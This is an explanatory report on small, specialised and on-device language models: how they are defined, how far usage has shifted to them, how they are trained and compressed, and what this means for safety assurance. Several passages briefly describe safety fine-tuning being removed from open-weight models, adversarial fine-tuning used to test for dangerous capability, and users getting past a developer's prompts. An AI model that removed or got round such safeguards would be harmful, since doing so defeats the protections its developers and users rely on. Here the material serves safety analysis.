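# Small, Specialised and On-Device AI Models: Why They Are Spreading and What They Mean for Safety Assurance

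## What counts as a small, specialised or on-device model, and what assurance means

Small, specialised and on-device AI models do work that people would otherwise send to a large general-purpose model in a data centre. A phone that summarises a message without contacting a server runs such a model, and so does a factory sensor that detects the sound of a failing bearing. These models raise a separate safety question because the usual safety routine for language models is designed for one company hosting one model that everybody connects to.

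"Small" refers to a model's size, "specialised" to the range of tasks it handles, and "on-device" to whose hardware runs it. Because these properties often coincide, people confuse them and apply safety arguments about one to another. A network that can only classify motor noise cannot write malware, but a small chat model on a phone will attempt nearly anything the user types, and its size alone doesn't prevent this.

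### Parameters, tokens and weights

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means using the trained model, when the parameters no longer change.

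Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models that anyone can download, reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. The trained model can run on one chip with 80 GB of memory.

In a "dense" model, every parameter helps produce every token. Many recent models instead have some layers made up of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small selector that picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, each such layer has 128 experts and uses four at a time, so only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters (about 4%) are active for any one token. All the parameters must still be stored, and they take up 60.8 GiB even after OpenAI compressed most of them to about four bits each, a technique called quantisation.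 The number of active parameters largely determines how much time and energy each token takes.

Tokens are also the usual measure of how much people use a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models. They found that the average request had grown from about 1,500 tokens of input to over 6,000, with about 400 tokens of output. They call a model open if its weights are publicly available, and closed if people can reach it only through a restricted API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a provider's servers.

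An open-weight model may run on a server rather than on the user's device. All the open-model traffic in that study ran on servers, since OpenRouter cannot record use of a model that runs on the user's own machine. A model on the user's phone also need not be open. For example, app developers access Apple's on-device model through a software framework in iOS, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

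### Size, breadth and place

The flagship models behind ChatGPT and Claude have the familiar combination of being large, general and hosted. Examples make the other combinations easier to understand.

Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a fairly large model specialised for programming. Its 32 billion parameters are far more than a phone can hold in working memory.

Apple's models are the obvious example of small general models on a phone. In June 2026 Apple announced a model for its own devices with 3 billion parameters, all of them active, and a larger one for its most capable hardware. The larger model has 20 billion parameters and activates between 1 and 4 billion of them, depending on the request. Apple keeps the full set in flash storage and copies only the needed part into working memory, because a phone has far more flash storage than working memory.

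At the far end are tiny networks with a single fixed purpose. *Benchmarking TinyML Systems* (2020) describes factory microcontrollers (the single-chip computers inside appliances and machines) that detect faults from sound, motor-bearing or motion data. The most common network of this kind waits for a wake phrase such as the one that starts a voice assistant, and according to *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) it was already running on billions of devices six years ago. The standard test for such systems, which Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021), in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, introduced, has just four tasks: spotting a keyword, noticing whether a certain thing is in view, classifying an image, and flagging an anomaly. None of these networks takes a free-text request, so a tester can write down every kind of output in advance. (The word "edge" is no help in telling the cases apart. *Advances in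 Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) uses "edge devices" for everything from mobile phones to microcontrollers.)

The language models in one experiment were small but not on-device, and they were specialised only by their instructions. In *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026) used them to work out from motion and door sensors what the resident of a house was doing. One "specialist" told relaxing from housekeeping, and the other told cooking from washing up. Both were the same general 8-billion-parameter model, given different written instructions and no retraining. Every request went over the internet to a hosted service.

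That last point matters for safety because "narrow" can describe what a model is able to do or merely what a system uses it for. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in steps and with tools. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that this model is typically a generalist, confined by the developer's prompts to a small part of its skills. Unlike the fault detector, which has no other skills, such a model keeps all of its skills, and a user who gets past the prompts can reach them.

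### Where "small" stops

There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Leveraging small language models for Text2SPARQL tasks* (2024), a paper on turning questions into database queries, sets the limit at one billion parameters. It calls this number arbitrary, but does check it against a survey of PC gamers, 57% of whom had a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, went up to 4 billion, which is also about what a 2026 flagship phone can run in compressed form. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion because larger models typically need a high-end graphics chip. Shirali and colleagues found upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion in the literature. Aubakirova and colleagues define small as fewer than 15 billion, medium as 15 to 70 billion, and large as 70 billion or more. Saad-Falcon,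 Narayan and colleagues at Stanford (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, set the limit for a "local" model at 20 billion active parameters.

Others avoid a fixed number. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) treats size as purely relative, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is small beside GPT-4 and large beside older models. The NVIDIA paper calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to be practical for one user. It argues that any parameter limit goes out of date as hardware improves, but adds that most models below 10 billion parameters would pass in 2025. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) defines size by training data. It calls a model small if it learned from a limited dataset, with no pre-trained features from data the user doesn't have, which makes even Apple's 3-billion-parameter model large.

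The disagreement looks academic until one applies the limits to particular models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Class under the limits of Aubakirova and colleagues | Within the 20-billion active limit of Saad-Falcon and colleagues? | Below 10 billion in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | large | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | medium | no | no |
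| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | medium | yes | no |
| Apple's larger on-device model | 20 billion | 1–4 billion | medium | yes | no |
| Apple's smaller on-device model | 3 billion | 3 billion | small | yes | yes |

The first row is awkward because the same model is large in one study and local in the other. Saad-Falcon and colleagues have a decent reason for counting active parameters, since they were measuring energy, and the energy a query uses depends on the parameters used to compute the answer. They treat storage as a separate constraint and note that gpt-oss-120b fits in a top-end Apple computer's 128 GB of memory. Few people own such a computer, so "local" here means that the model can run on some machine that people can buy.

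The choice of definition also affects how to read the results. The best single local model in the Stanford study, gpt-oss-120b, successfully handled 71.4% of the test queries on average, against 49.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter. These findings are partly about different models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A rise in traffic to gpt-oss-120b would count as growth for local models under one definition and for large models under the other.

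The hardware test probably comes closest to what people mean by "small". It sensibly counts gpt-oss-20b as small, because the model runs in as little as 16 GB of memory despite exceeding the 10-billion-parameter guide figure. But nobody can apply the test to a usage log, which records a model's name and nothing about the devices it might have run on, so parameter counts will stay in use. A statistic about small models means little unless readers know the size limit used.

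### Claim, evidence and argument

Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its parts are a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The claim includes the stated use because the same model running on a phone might be acceptably safe for sorting notifications but far from safe enough for giving advice on drug doses.

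For example, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it claimed that an attacker could not retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's own risk framework, for biological, chemical or cyber harm. To test this, OpenAI fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen data) to be as dangerous as possible in those areas and tested the result. An internal safety group reviewed the work, and outside experts commented on the method. The argument is roughly that OpenAI has some of the best training tools in the industry and failed to reach the threshold despite trying hard, so attackers with worse tools will probably fail too.

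A critic can accept the test results and still object that the weights stay available permanently while training methods improve, so an attacker in three years may have better tools than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI also argued that the release added little, because on most of the biological tests some existing open model already came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b. This partly answers the objection, but it supports a weaker claim, about how much difference the release makes rather than how dangerous the model is.

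With small models the argument can fail in a less obvious place, the step from a good benchmark score to a claim of safety. Shaik and colleagues ran five standard benchmark suites on 26 small models, with more than 740,000 prompts and answers. In most of the suites an automated judge scores each answer 0 for harmful, 1 for safe and 0.5 for ambiguous, and the benchmark reports the average. The small models gave many ambiguous answers, often because they had not coped with the question. A model that answers a dangerous request with gibberish gets 0.5, though the answer shows only that it didn't manage the task. The ranking of the models changed substantially depending on how ambiguous answers were counted. The scores are evidence of something, but they don't establish that a model is safe, and Shaik and colleagues call such benchmarks "insufficient as standalone evidence" for small models.

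### The hosted model as the reference case

The baseline for comparison is the arrangement the NVIDIA paper calls standard, in which a central cloud service uses one generalist model to answer a large volume of very different requests from applications. The provider of such a service can test the model before release, watch how people use it, correct it centrally and withdraw it, though a given provider may not do these things well. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss describes the control a provider loses when it releases a model for others to run. After release, determined attackers can train away the model's refusals, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. Some developers will also have to rebuild the safeguards that OpenAI's own service supplies.

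The results of testing before release carry over to users only if they run the model the provider tested. A customer who fine-tunes that model, or compresses it to fit a phone, is running a different one. The results can still apply when someone other than the provider runs the model. OpenAI could test gpt-oss-120b without expecting to run most of the copies, and it tried to anticipate other people's alterations by making some of the most harmful ones itself.

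Monitoring use, by contrast, requires one operator, or at least one point through which all requests pass, and the number of models hardly matters. OpenRouter logs metadata for models from over 60 providers and sorts a sample of about 0.25% of prompts by topic, from users who have opted in. Central hosting makes monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it. Apple runs its bigger models on servers that it says never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. A provider that keeps such a promise gives up much of its ability to monitor use, even though it still hosts the model.

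Central correction depends on users sharing one model that the provider hosts. The provider changes the model, or a filter in front of it, and every user gets the new version on their next request. If forty customers have each fine-tuned a variant, somebody has to make the correction forty times and check that it works in each. If the variants run on the customers' own machines, the original provider may not know that they exist.

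An operator can fully withdraw a model only if it controls every copy, which it doesn't when the weights are open. A phone maker that ships a closed model inside its operating system has partial control, since it can replace the model only on phones that install the next update.

OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other parties will build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. A provider that hosts its own model can make claims about the safety of the whole system, but OpenAI can make them only about the gpt-oss model itself, so each organisation that builds on it has to supply the rest of the safety argument.

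## How much use has moved to smaller models

In 2026 a lot of AI use moved to cheaper models and to models with open weights. It is much harder to tell how much moved to small models, because the companies that publish usage figures see only the requests that pass through their own servers and seldom sort them by model size. Tests of how many queries a small model could answer don't measure how many it receives, since people may keep sending them to a large one.

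### The OpenRouter study and its blind spots

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most direct attempt to count use by model size. Their records cover more than 100 trillion tokens and show which model the user chose, when, and how many tokens went in and came out, but not the text. Their comparison of sizes runs from November 2024 to November 2025 and covers only open-weight models, which had grown to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of that period. It therefore leaves out switches between closed models, such as from Anthropic's most expensive model to its cheapest.

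Within the open-weight traffic, models under 15 billion parameters lost share over the year, although developers kept releasing new ones. No small model led for long. Medium models, from 15 to 70 billion parameters, were barely used until Qwen2.5 Coder 32B came out in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-20b then drew more users to that class during 2025, and large models gained share too. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users want a balance of capability and efficiency, and that small models may no longer dominate open-weight use.

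A falling share of OpenRouter's traffic need not mean falling use, because total traffic was growing so fast. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis by a French business news site, put that traffic at about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 and more than 380 trillion eleven months later. A group of models that lost half its share over that period would still have handled about nine times as many tokens a month at the end as at the start.

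The open-weight users in the study were also an unusual sample. They used more than half of their tokens for roleplay, including interactive fiction and chats with invented characters, and another 15 to 20% for programming. A company choosing a model to sort invoices has different needs and may make a very different choice.

The biggest gap in the data, which Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge, is local use. Small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines, so total use of them may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a reply from the developer-tools company Mozilla.ai, focuses on this gap. Models below 15 billion parameters can run on consumer graphics cards and even ordinary processors, using programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, and none of those requests reach OpenRouter. Mozilla.ai thinks it "highly probable"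 that people use small models widely for tasks such as translation, summarisation and processing local data.

Mozilla.ai is right about the coverage, but it doesn't say how much use is missing. Its post promotes its own any-llm tools, which can log requests to a model on the user's laptop. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the claim, though it may also be able to use these tools to test it.

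OpenRouter's data also misses much large-model use because, as JDN notes, many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through the big cloud providers. YipitData, a firm that sells market data, found that OpenRouter's users, who are probably more price-sensitive than most, moved to low-cost models far more quickly than other customers. OpenRouter therefore undercounts self-hosted small models and probably exaggerates how fast the average paying customer is giving up expensive models. Nobody has good enough data to tell which error is larger.

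### Cheap and open models in 2026

The move to open weights went much further after the study ended. In a snapshot from around June 2026, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put open-weight models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could classify as open or closed. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar gateway for software teams. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models went from 13% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 to 56% in August, when they accounted for only 14% of spending. The August figures imply that an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one.

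An open-weight model can be very large, though. In April 2026 the most-used model on OpenRouter was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, according to Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), a post on a marketing firm's blog. That is roughly 67 times the OpenRouter study's upper limit for a small model.

The rankings that OpenRouter published in late November 2026 are harder to interpret because they list models by name, without parameter counts. Five of the ten leaders that week had "Flash" or "Luna" in their names, labels that developers give to their cheaper or faster models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reports that the whole platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. The five models processed about 97 trillion, a little under half of the total. Claude Opus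 5.5, one of the most capable models available, had about 3%. Cheaper models were clearly popular, but a label like "Flash" doesn't show whether a model is small enough to run on a laptop.

Counting tokens also hides some of the most relevant use. In mid-September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that makes decisions inside other software and returns them in a fixed format rather than as free text. TechCentral.ie reports that almost 13% of the paying teams on Vercel's gateway tried it within a day, a record for the platform. Launch-day trials are weak evidence of lasting use, but Jev's use on OpenRouter was still high seven weeks later. In the week beginning 2 November, two versions of Jev handled about 978 million requests in OpenRouter's 10,000-token class, more than any other named model and roughly a fifth of all requests in that class.

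Yet Jev is nowhere in the top ten by tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely contained more than 20,000 tokens of input, so a single one of them can weigh as much in a token count as twenty decisions of 1,000 tokens each. Specialised models do many short jobs, and a ranking by tokens will nearly always make them look less important than a ranking by requests. (Jev shows only that a specialised model can spread quickly. The published figures don't give its size.)

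### Gartner's forecasts

People who argue that the shift is under way often cite Gartner, which sells research and advice to both buyers and suppliers of technology. In April 2025 it predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models "at least three times more" than general-purpose large language models, by volume (Gartner, 2025).

Three months later, Gartner (2025) made a different forecast for the same year, that "more than half of the GenAI models used by enterprises will be domain-specific", up from 1% in 2024. It defined domain-specific as specific to an industry or a business function. In October Gartner (2025) repeated this forecast almost word for word, but for 2028. It didn't explain the new date or describe it as a revision.

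The April forecast is about how much organisations use each kind of model, while the July one is about how many models they have. A bank with nine narrow models and one general assistant would easily satisfy the July forecast, even if staff sent 95% of their requests to the assistant.

Neither forecast is strictly about size. The April announcement treats retrieval-augmented generation as one way for a company to create a specialised model from a large one. In this technique, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the request without changing the model's parameters. On a broad reading, a frontier model connected to a company's files would count towards the "small, task-specific" total.

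Gartner's spending figures allow a rough check. The table leaves out platforms and development tools.

| Year, and when Gartner gave the figure | General-purpose models | Specialised models | Specialised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (July 2025) | $5.4 billion | $0.3 billion | 5% |
| 2025 (July 2025) | $13.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 8% |
| 2025 (July 2026) | $11.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 12% |
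| 2026 (July 2026) | $23.4 billion | $4.9 billion | 17% |

Gartner (2026) expected spending on specialised models to triple in 2026, rising by $3.3 billion. It expected spending on general-purpose models to rise by about $11.9 billion in the same year. The general-purpose market is still nearly five times the size of the specialised one.

This doesn't refute either forecast, because a company that fine-tunes a free model and runs it on computers it already owns may spend almost nothing on the model. Gartner also argued that specialised models have more impact than the spending on them suggests. But the forecasts are unconfirmed and come from a firm with customers on both sides of the market, and the spending figures don't show that specialised models had overtaken general ones by 2026.

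### Models that come with the phone

Phone makers can spread small models without users deciding to adopt them. Apple builds its models into its devices' software, and Google ships a small model called Gemini Nano on some Android phones. People may buy these phones for other reasons, such as a better camera.

Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of use. A phone may lack the hardware to run the model, as many will for the larger of Apple's two on-device models. Its owner may never open the features that depend on the model, or may turn them off. Even a feature people use every day may run on a server, since Apple also has larger models there. A better measure would be the number of requests processed entirely on the phone, but outsiders can't count those the way they count tokens on OpenRouter.

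Large device counts can also mislead because they may include models that didn't replace a large language model. Wake-phrase networks run on billions of devices, for example, but nobody had been using large language models to detect wake phrases.

### Revenue at the frontier developers

The companies that sell frontier models are growing very fast, which suggests that small models are not replacing frontier models across the board. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), a reposted news article, reports that Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, citing the company's stock-market filing. About 80% of it came from metered use rather than subscriptions. The article also relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had told investors to expect $35 billion in 2026 and three times as much the year after.

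Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, can see which developers its business customers pay. According to Freedom Bunker, the share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026, while the share paying OpenAI was 40.6%, the same as a year earlier. Card data are the closest evidence here to a survey of adoption, but they don't count the models a company has in production. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines doesn't pay a developer for it, so even heavy use of small models can be missing from these figures.

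The revenue is good evidence against wholesale replacement but much weaker evidence against a move to smaller models, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheaper tiers. In TechCentral.ie's breakdown of OpenAI's sales on Vercel's gateway for 4 to 16 September 2026, the two expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of tokens and 71% of spending. The cheap ones, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens for about a ninth of the money, which makes their tokens at least eighteen times cheaper on average. OpenAI's revenue can therefore grow from a minority of expensive requests while most of its tokens go through the cheap tiers.

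A small number of heavy buyers also account for much of the total spending. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report on Ramp's data, puts the median company's AI spending at $12 to $15 per employee per month. Companies in the top tenth spend $600 to $1,000. Demand for programming agents is strongest in technology and finance, and Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, doubts that a medical office or a car dealership needs to spend that much. Frontier developers' revenue is therefore a poor guide to which models such ordinary businesses use.

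Even the heavy buyers showed signs of economising. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by only 1.5% across August and September 2026, after a 42% jump in July, although they kept using more tokens. UA.News reports that Kharazian attributes the slowdown to companies sending some requests to cheaper models, as well as to budget limits and price competition. OpenAI, for example, halved what it charged developers for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September. Customers who stay with the same model after a price cut also spend less, so the spending totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from moves to smaller models. Spending growth then picked up to 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October.

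### Replacement, addition and division of labour

Growth in small-model use in a usage log can come from replacement, additional use or a division of work. A law firm might stop sending contracts to a frontier model and have an 8-billion-parameter model read them instead, which is replacement. It might start summarising every incoming email because the small model makes this nearly free, which adds use without reducing use of the large model. Or it might split a single job, with the large model planning the work and the small one doing the routine steps.

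A temporary price cut in 2026 was close to a natural experiment on whether cheaper models replace more expensive ones. OpenAI discounted two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, but not the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. Shopot's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reproduces an OpenRouter analysis which found that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 11% for Sol. Use of OpenAI's other models fell a little, and use of other developers' models rose slightly. If customers had simply been switching from Sol to the discounted models, Sol's use should have fallen.

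Most of the new use therefore seems to be additional rather than taken from competitors. This isn't certain, because the platform was growing anyway and Sol might have grown faster without the discount. Some customers may also have moved work to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Competitors' use rose in absolute terms, even though their share of all tokens fell as the discounted models' share went from 0.7% to 7.8%.

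Customers do replace models with cheaper ones, but the best-documented case is a switch between two large models. On Vercel's gateway, nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August 2026. TechCentral.ie reports that the most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, another frontier model from the same company at about half the price.

The division of labour between small and large models is easiest to see in programming. Amplifying, which lists prices for coding models, describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as a small, fast model for repeated tasks and for "subagents", helper programs that do parts of a job alongside Anthropic's larger Sonnet or Opus models. It also lists Mellum2.1, a model from the software company JetBrains with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. Developers can run Mellum2.1 on their own machines to search a codebase, make edits and check fixes. Both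 companies profit from this arrangement, so their descriptions are partly advertising, and a price list doesn't show how many customers work this way. If many do, cheaper small models could increase the use of large ones, since a coding agent that costs less to run is worth running more often.

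## How small models are made capable

Developers have four main ways to make a small model capable. They can train it for longer, train it on the outputs of a larger model, shrink a larger model until it fits, or fine-tune an existing model for one job. They often combine these methods, and all except longer training start from an existing model.

### Longer training

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is low if the model usually gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

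L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because no model can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text, and it is the only term that more text reduces.

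Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. To process one token, a dense model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Once training is over, only the 2N remains. (This ignores the extra work of looking back over a long document.)

With a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model can be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computing power but on far less text.

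But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use also has to pay to run the model, and may do better with a much smaller one trained for far longer.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 | 1,875 |
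| Operations to train (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token when running (2N) | 140 billion | 16 billion |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.97 | 2.02 |

The 8-billion-parameter model costs about 22% more to train but just over a ninth as much per token to run. The savings cover the extra training cost after about 1.1 trillion tokens, which OpenRouter's users were processing in under an hour by November 2026. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added running costs to the formula and found that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

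The small model is still slightly worse. Its loss is 0.05 higher, so on average it gives the correct next token a probability about 5% lower. More text would not close the gap, because the formula gives an 8-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.99 even with unlimited text.

That limit depends heavily on the constants. The table uses those from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With the original constants, the 8-billion-parameter model would overtake the 70-billion one after roughly 56 trillion tokens, but with the corrected constants it never does.

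Even the corrected estimate may overstate how well the small model performs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality kept improving. However, they found that formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate how much extra text helps at extreme ones, and the small model's ratio of 1,875 is far above the ordinary range.

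### Distillation

In ordinary training, the text supplies one right answer at each position, the token that comes next. Distillation also trains the small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible token. After "She poured the tea into the", the text might continue with "cup", while the teacher gives 60% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and almost nothing to "Thursday". The student therefore gets much more information from the same sentence.

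Training adjusts the student to minimise

(1 − λ) × H(y, q) + λ × H(p, q)

where y is the actual next token, p is the teacher's set of probabilities and q is the student's. H is the cross-entropy, which is high when the student gives low probabilities to the tokens it should favour. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary training, and at 1 the student learns only to match the teacher.

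This method requires the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer who can't get the probabilities can have the teacher write worked solutions or conversations instead, and train the student on them as ordinary text. Text that a model generates for training is called synthetic data.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 in this way to train several smaller models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 62% four months later. Part of the gain probably comes from the distilled model working through a problem at length before answering, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

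Distillation isn't always the best use of computing power. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) estimates how well a student will perform for a given split of computing power between student and teacher. If a teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computing power that grows with the student's size. If the developer needs just one student and would have to train the teacher too, ordinary training is better.

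For the models in the table above, training a 70-billion-parameter teacher for a single 8-billion-parameter student would add 5.9 × 10²³ operations, nearly doubling the training compute. The developer must also run the teacher on the training text, which takes 140 billion operations per token, about three times the 48 billion needed to train the student on the same token. With twenty students, the developer trains the teacher only once and can reuse its saved outputs for all of them.

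### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to a model's output. Setting scattered parameters to zero saves little, because the zeros still take up space unless the software or chip can skip them. Removing whole layers, or whole rows and columns from the tables of parameters, makes the model smaller. Developers usually have to train the pruned model further to recover lost performance, and they can use the original model as the teacher.

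Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. An extreme case is Bonsai 27B, which PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, released in July 2026. PrismML started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters and normally stores each in 16 bits:

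27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB

In the smallest version, which PrismML's *Bonsai 27B gguf* describes, each parameter is only a plus or a minus sign. Every group of 128 parameters shares one 16-bit number that sets their size. If that number is 0.02, every parameter in the group is either +0.02 or −0.02. The average is 1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per parameter, and the exact count is nearer 27.3 billion:

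27.3 billion × 1.125 ÷ 8 = 3.8 GB

PrismML gives the size as about 3.9 GB. It also offers a "ternary" version that allows zero as a third value, and PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* puts this at 5.9 GB in theory and 7.2 GB with current software. The company tested both versions on 15 benchmarks:

| Skill | Original (54 GB) | Ternary (7.2 GB) | One-bit (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
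| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Instruction following | 78.5 | 71.8 | 65.7 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML says the one-bit model keeps 89.5% of the original's performance and calls the loss "modest and predictable", but the error rate more than doubles on two benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam, wrong answers rise from 6.6% to 17.3%. On τ²-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks with tools while talking to a user, failures rise from 17% to 39%.

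Different compression methods also weaken different abilities. An ordinary "2-bit" version of the same Qwen model, which actually averages 2.8 bits, scores 57.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 87.1 for one-bit Bonsai. But it scores higher than one-bit Bonsai on MMLU-Redux, by 88.9 to 82.8. PrismML points out that casual testing would miss the ordinary version's sharp drop in mathematics. Testing only mathematics would likewise miss much of what Bonsai has lost.

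An ordinary "4-bit" version scores 85.0, almost the same as the original, but takes up 17.6 GB. Anyone with enough memory for it has little reason to accept the losses of the one-bit version. For a phone, the more useful comparison would be with a smaller model of the same file size, such as one with 7 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, which also comes to 3.9 GB. PrismML's table doesn't include one, as all its rival versions come from models with 27 or 31 billion parameters.

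There is little outside evidence on Bonsai. hipfire, a project that repackaged Bonsai for AMD graphics chips, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so lower is better. The one-bit version scored 17.8, compared with 7.4 for a 4-bit version of the original Qwen model. The test used only eight passages of 512 tokens, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a gap this large suggests that the compressed model became much worse at predicting ordinary prose, even though it kept its mathematical ability.

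A model whose file fits on a phone may still need too much memory, time or battery to be practical. It needs memory for the text it is processing as well as for its parameters. PrismML measured total memory use of 5.2 GB with 4,000 tokens of text and 11.6 GB with 100,000 when the software did not also compress the stored text. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. The phone generates about 11 tokens per second and uses one percentage point of battery for every 672 tokens. A long, 10,000-token piece of reasoning would therefore take about 15 minutes and use about 15% of the battery.

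### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all of an 8-billion-parameter model means adjusting 8 billion numbers and storing a new 16 GB copy for each job. A low-rank adapter avoids most of this. A model's layers consist largely of matrices, which are tables of parameters. The developer leaves such a matrix, W, unchanged and trains a correction to it, so that the model uses

W + BA

in place of W. (A and B here are small matrices, unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.)

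Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, but A and B together contain only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. The shared dimension, here 16, is the adapter's rank. The developer usually starts with B full of zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training then changes only A and B.

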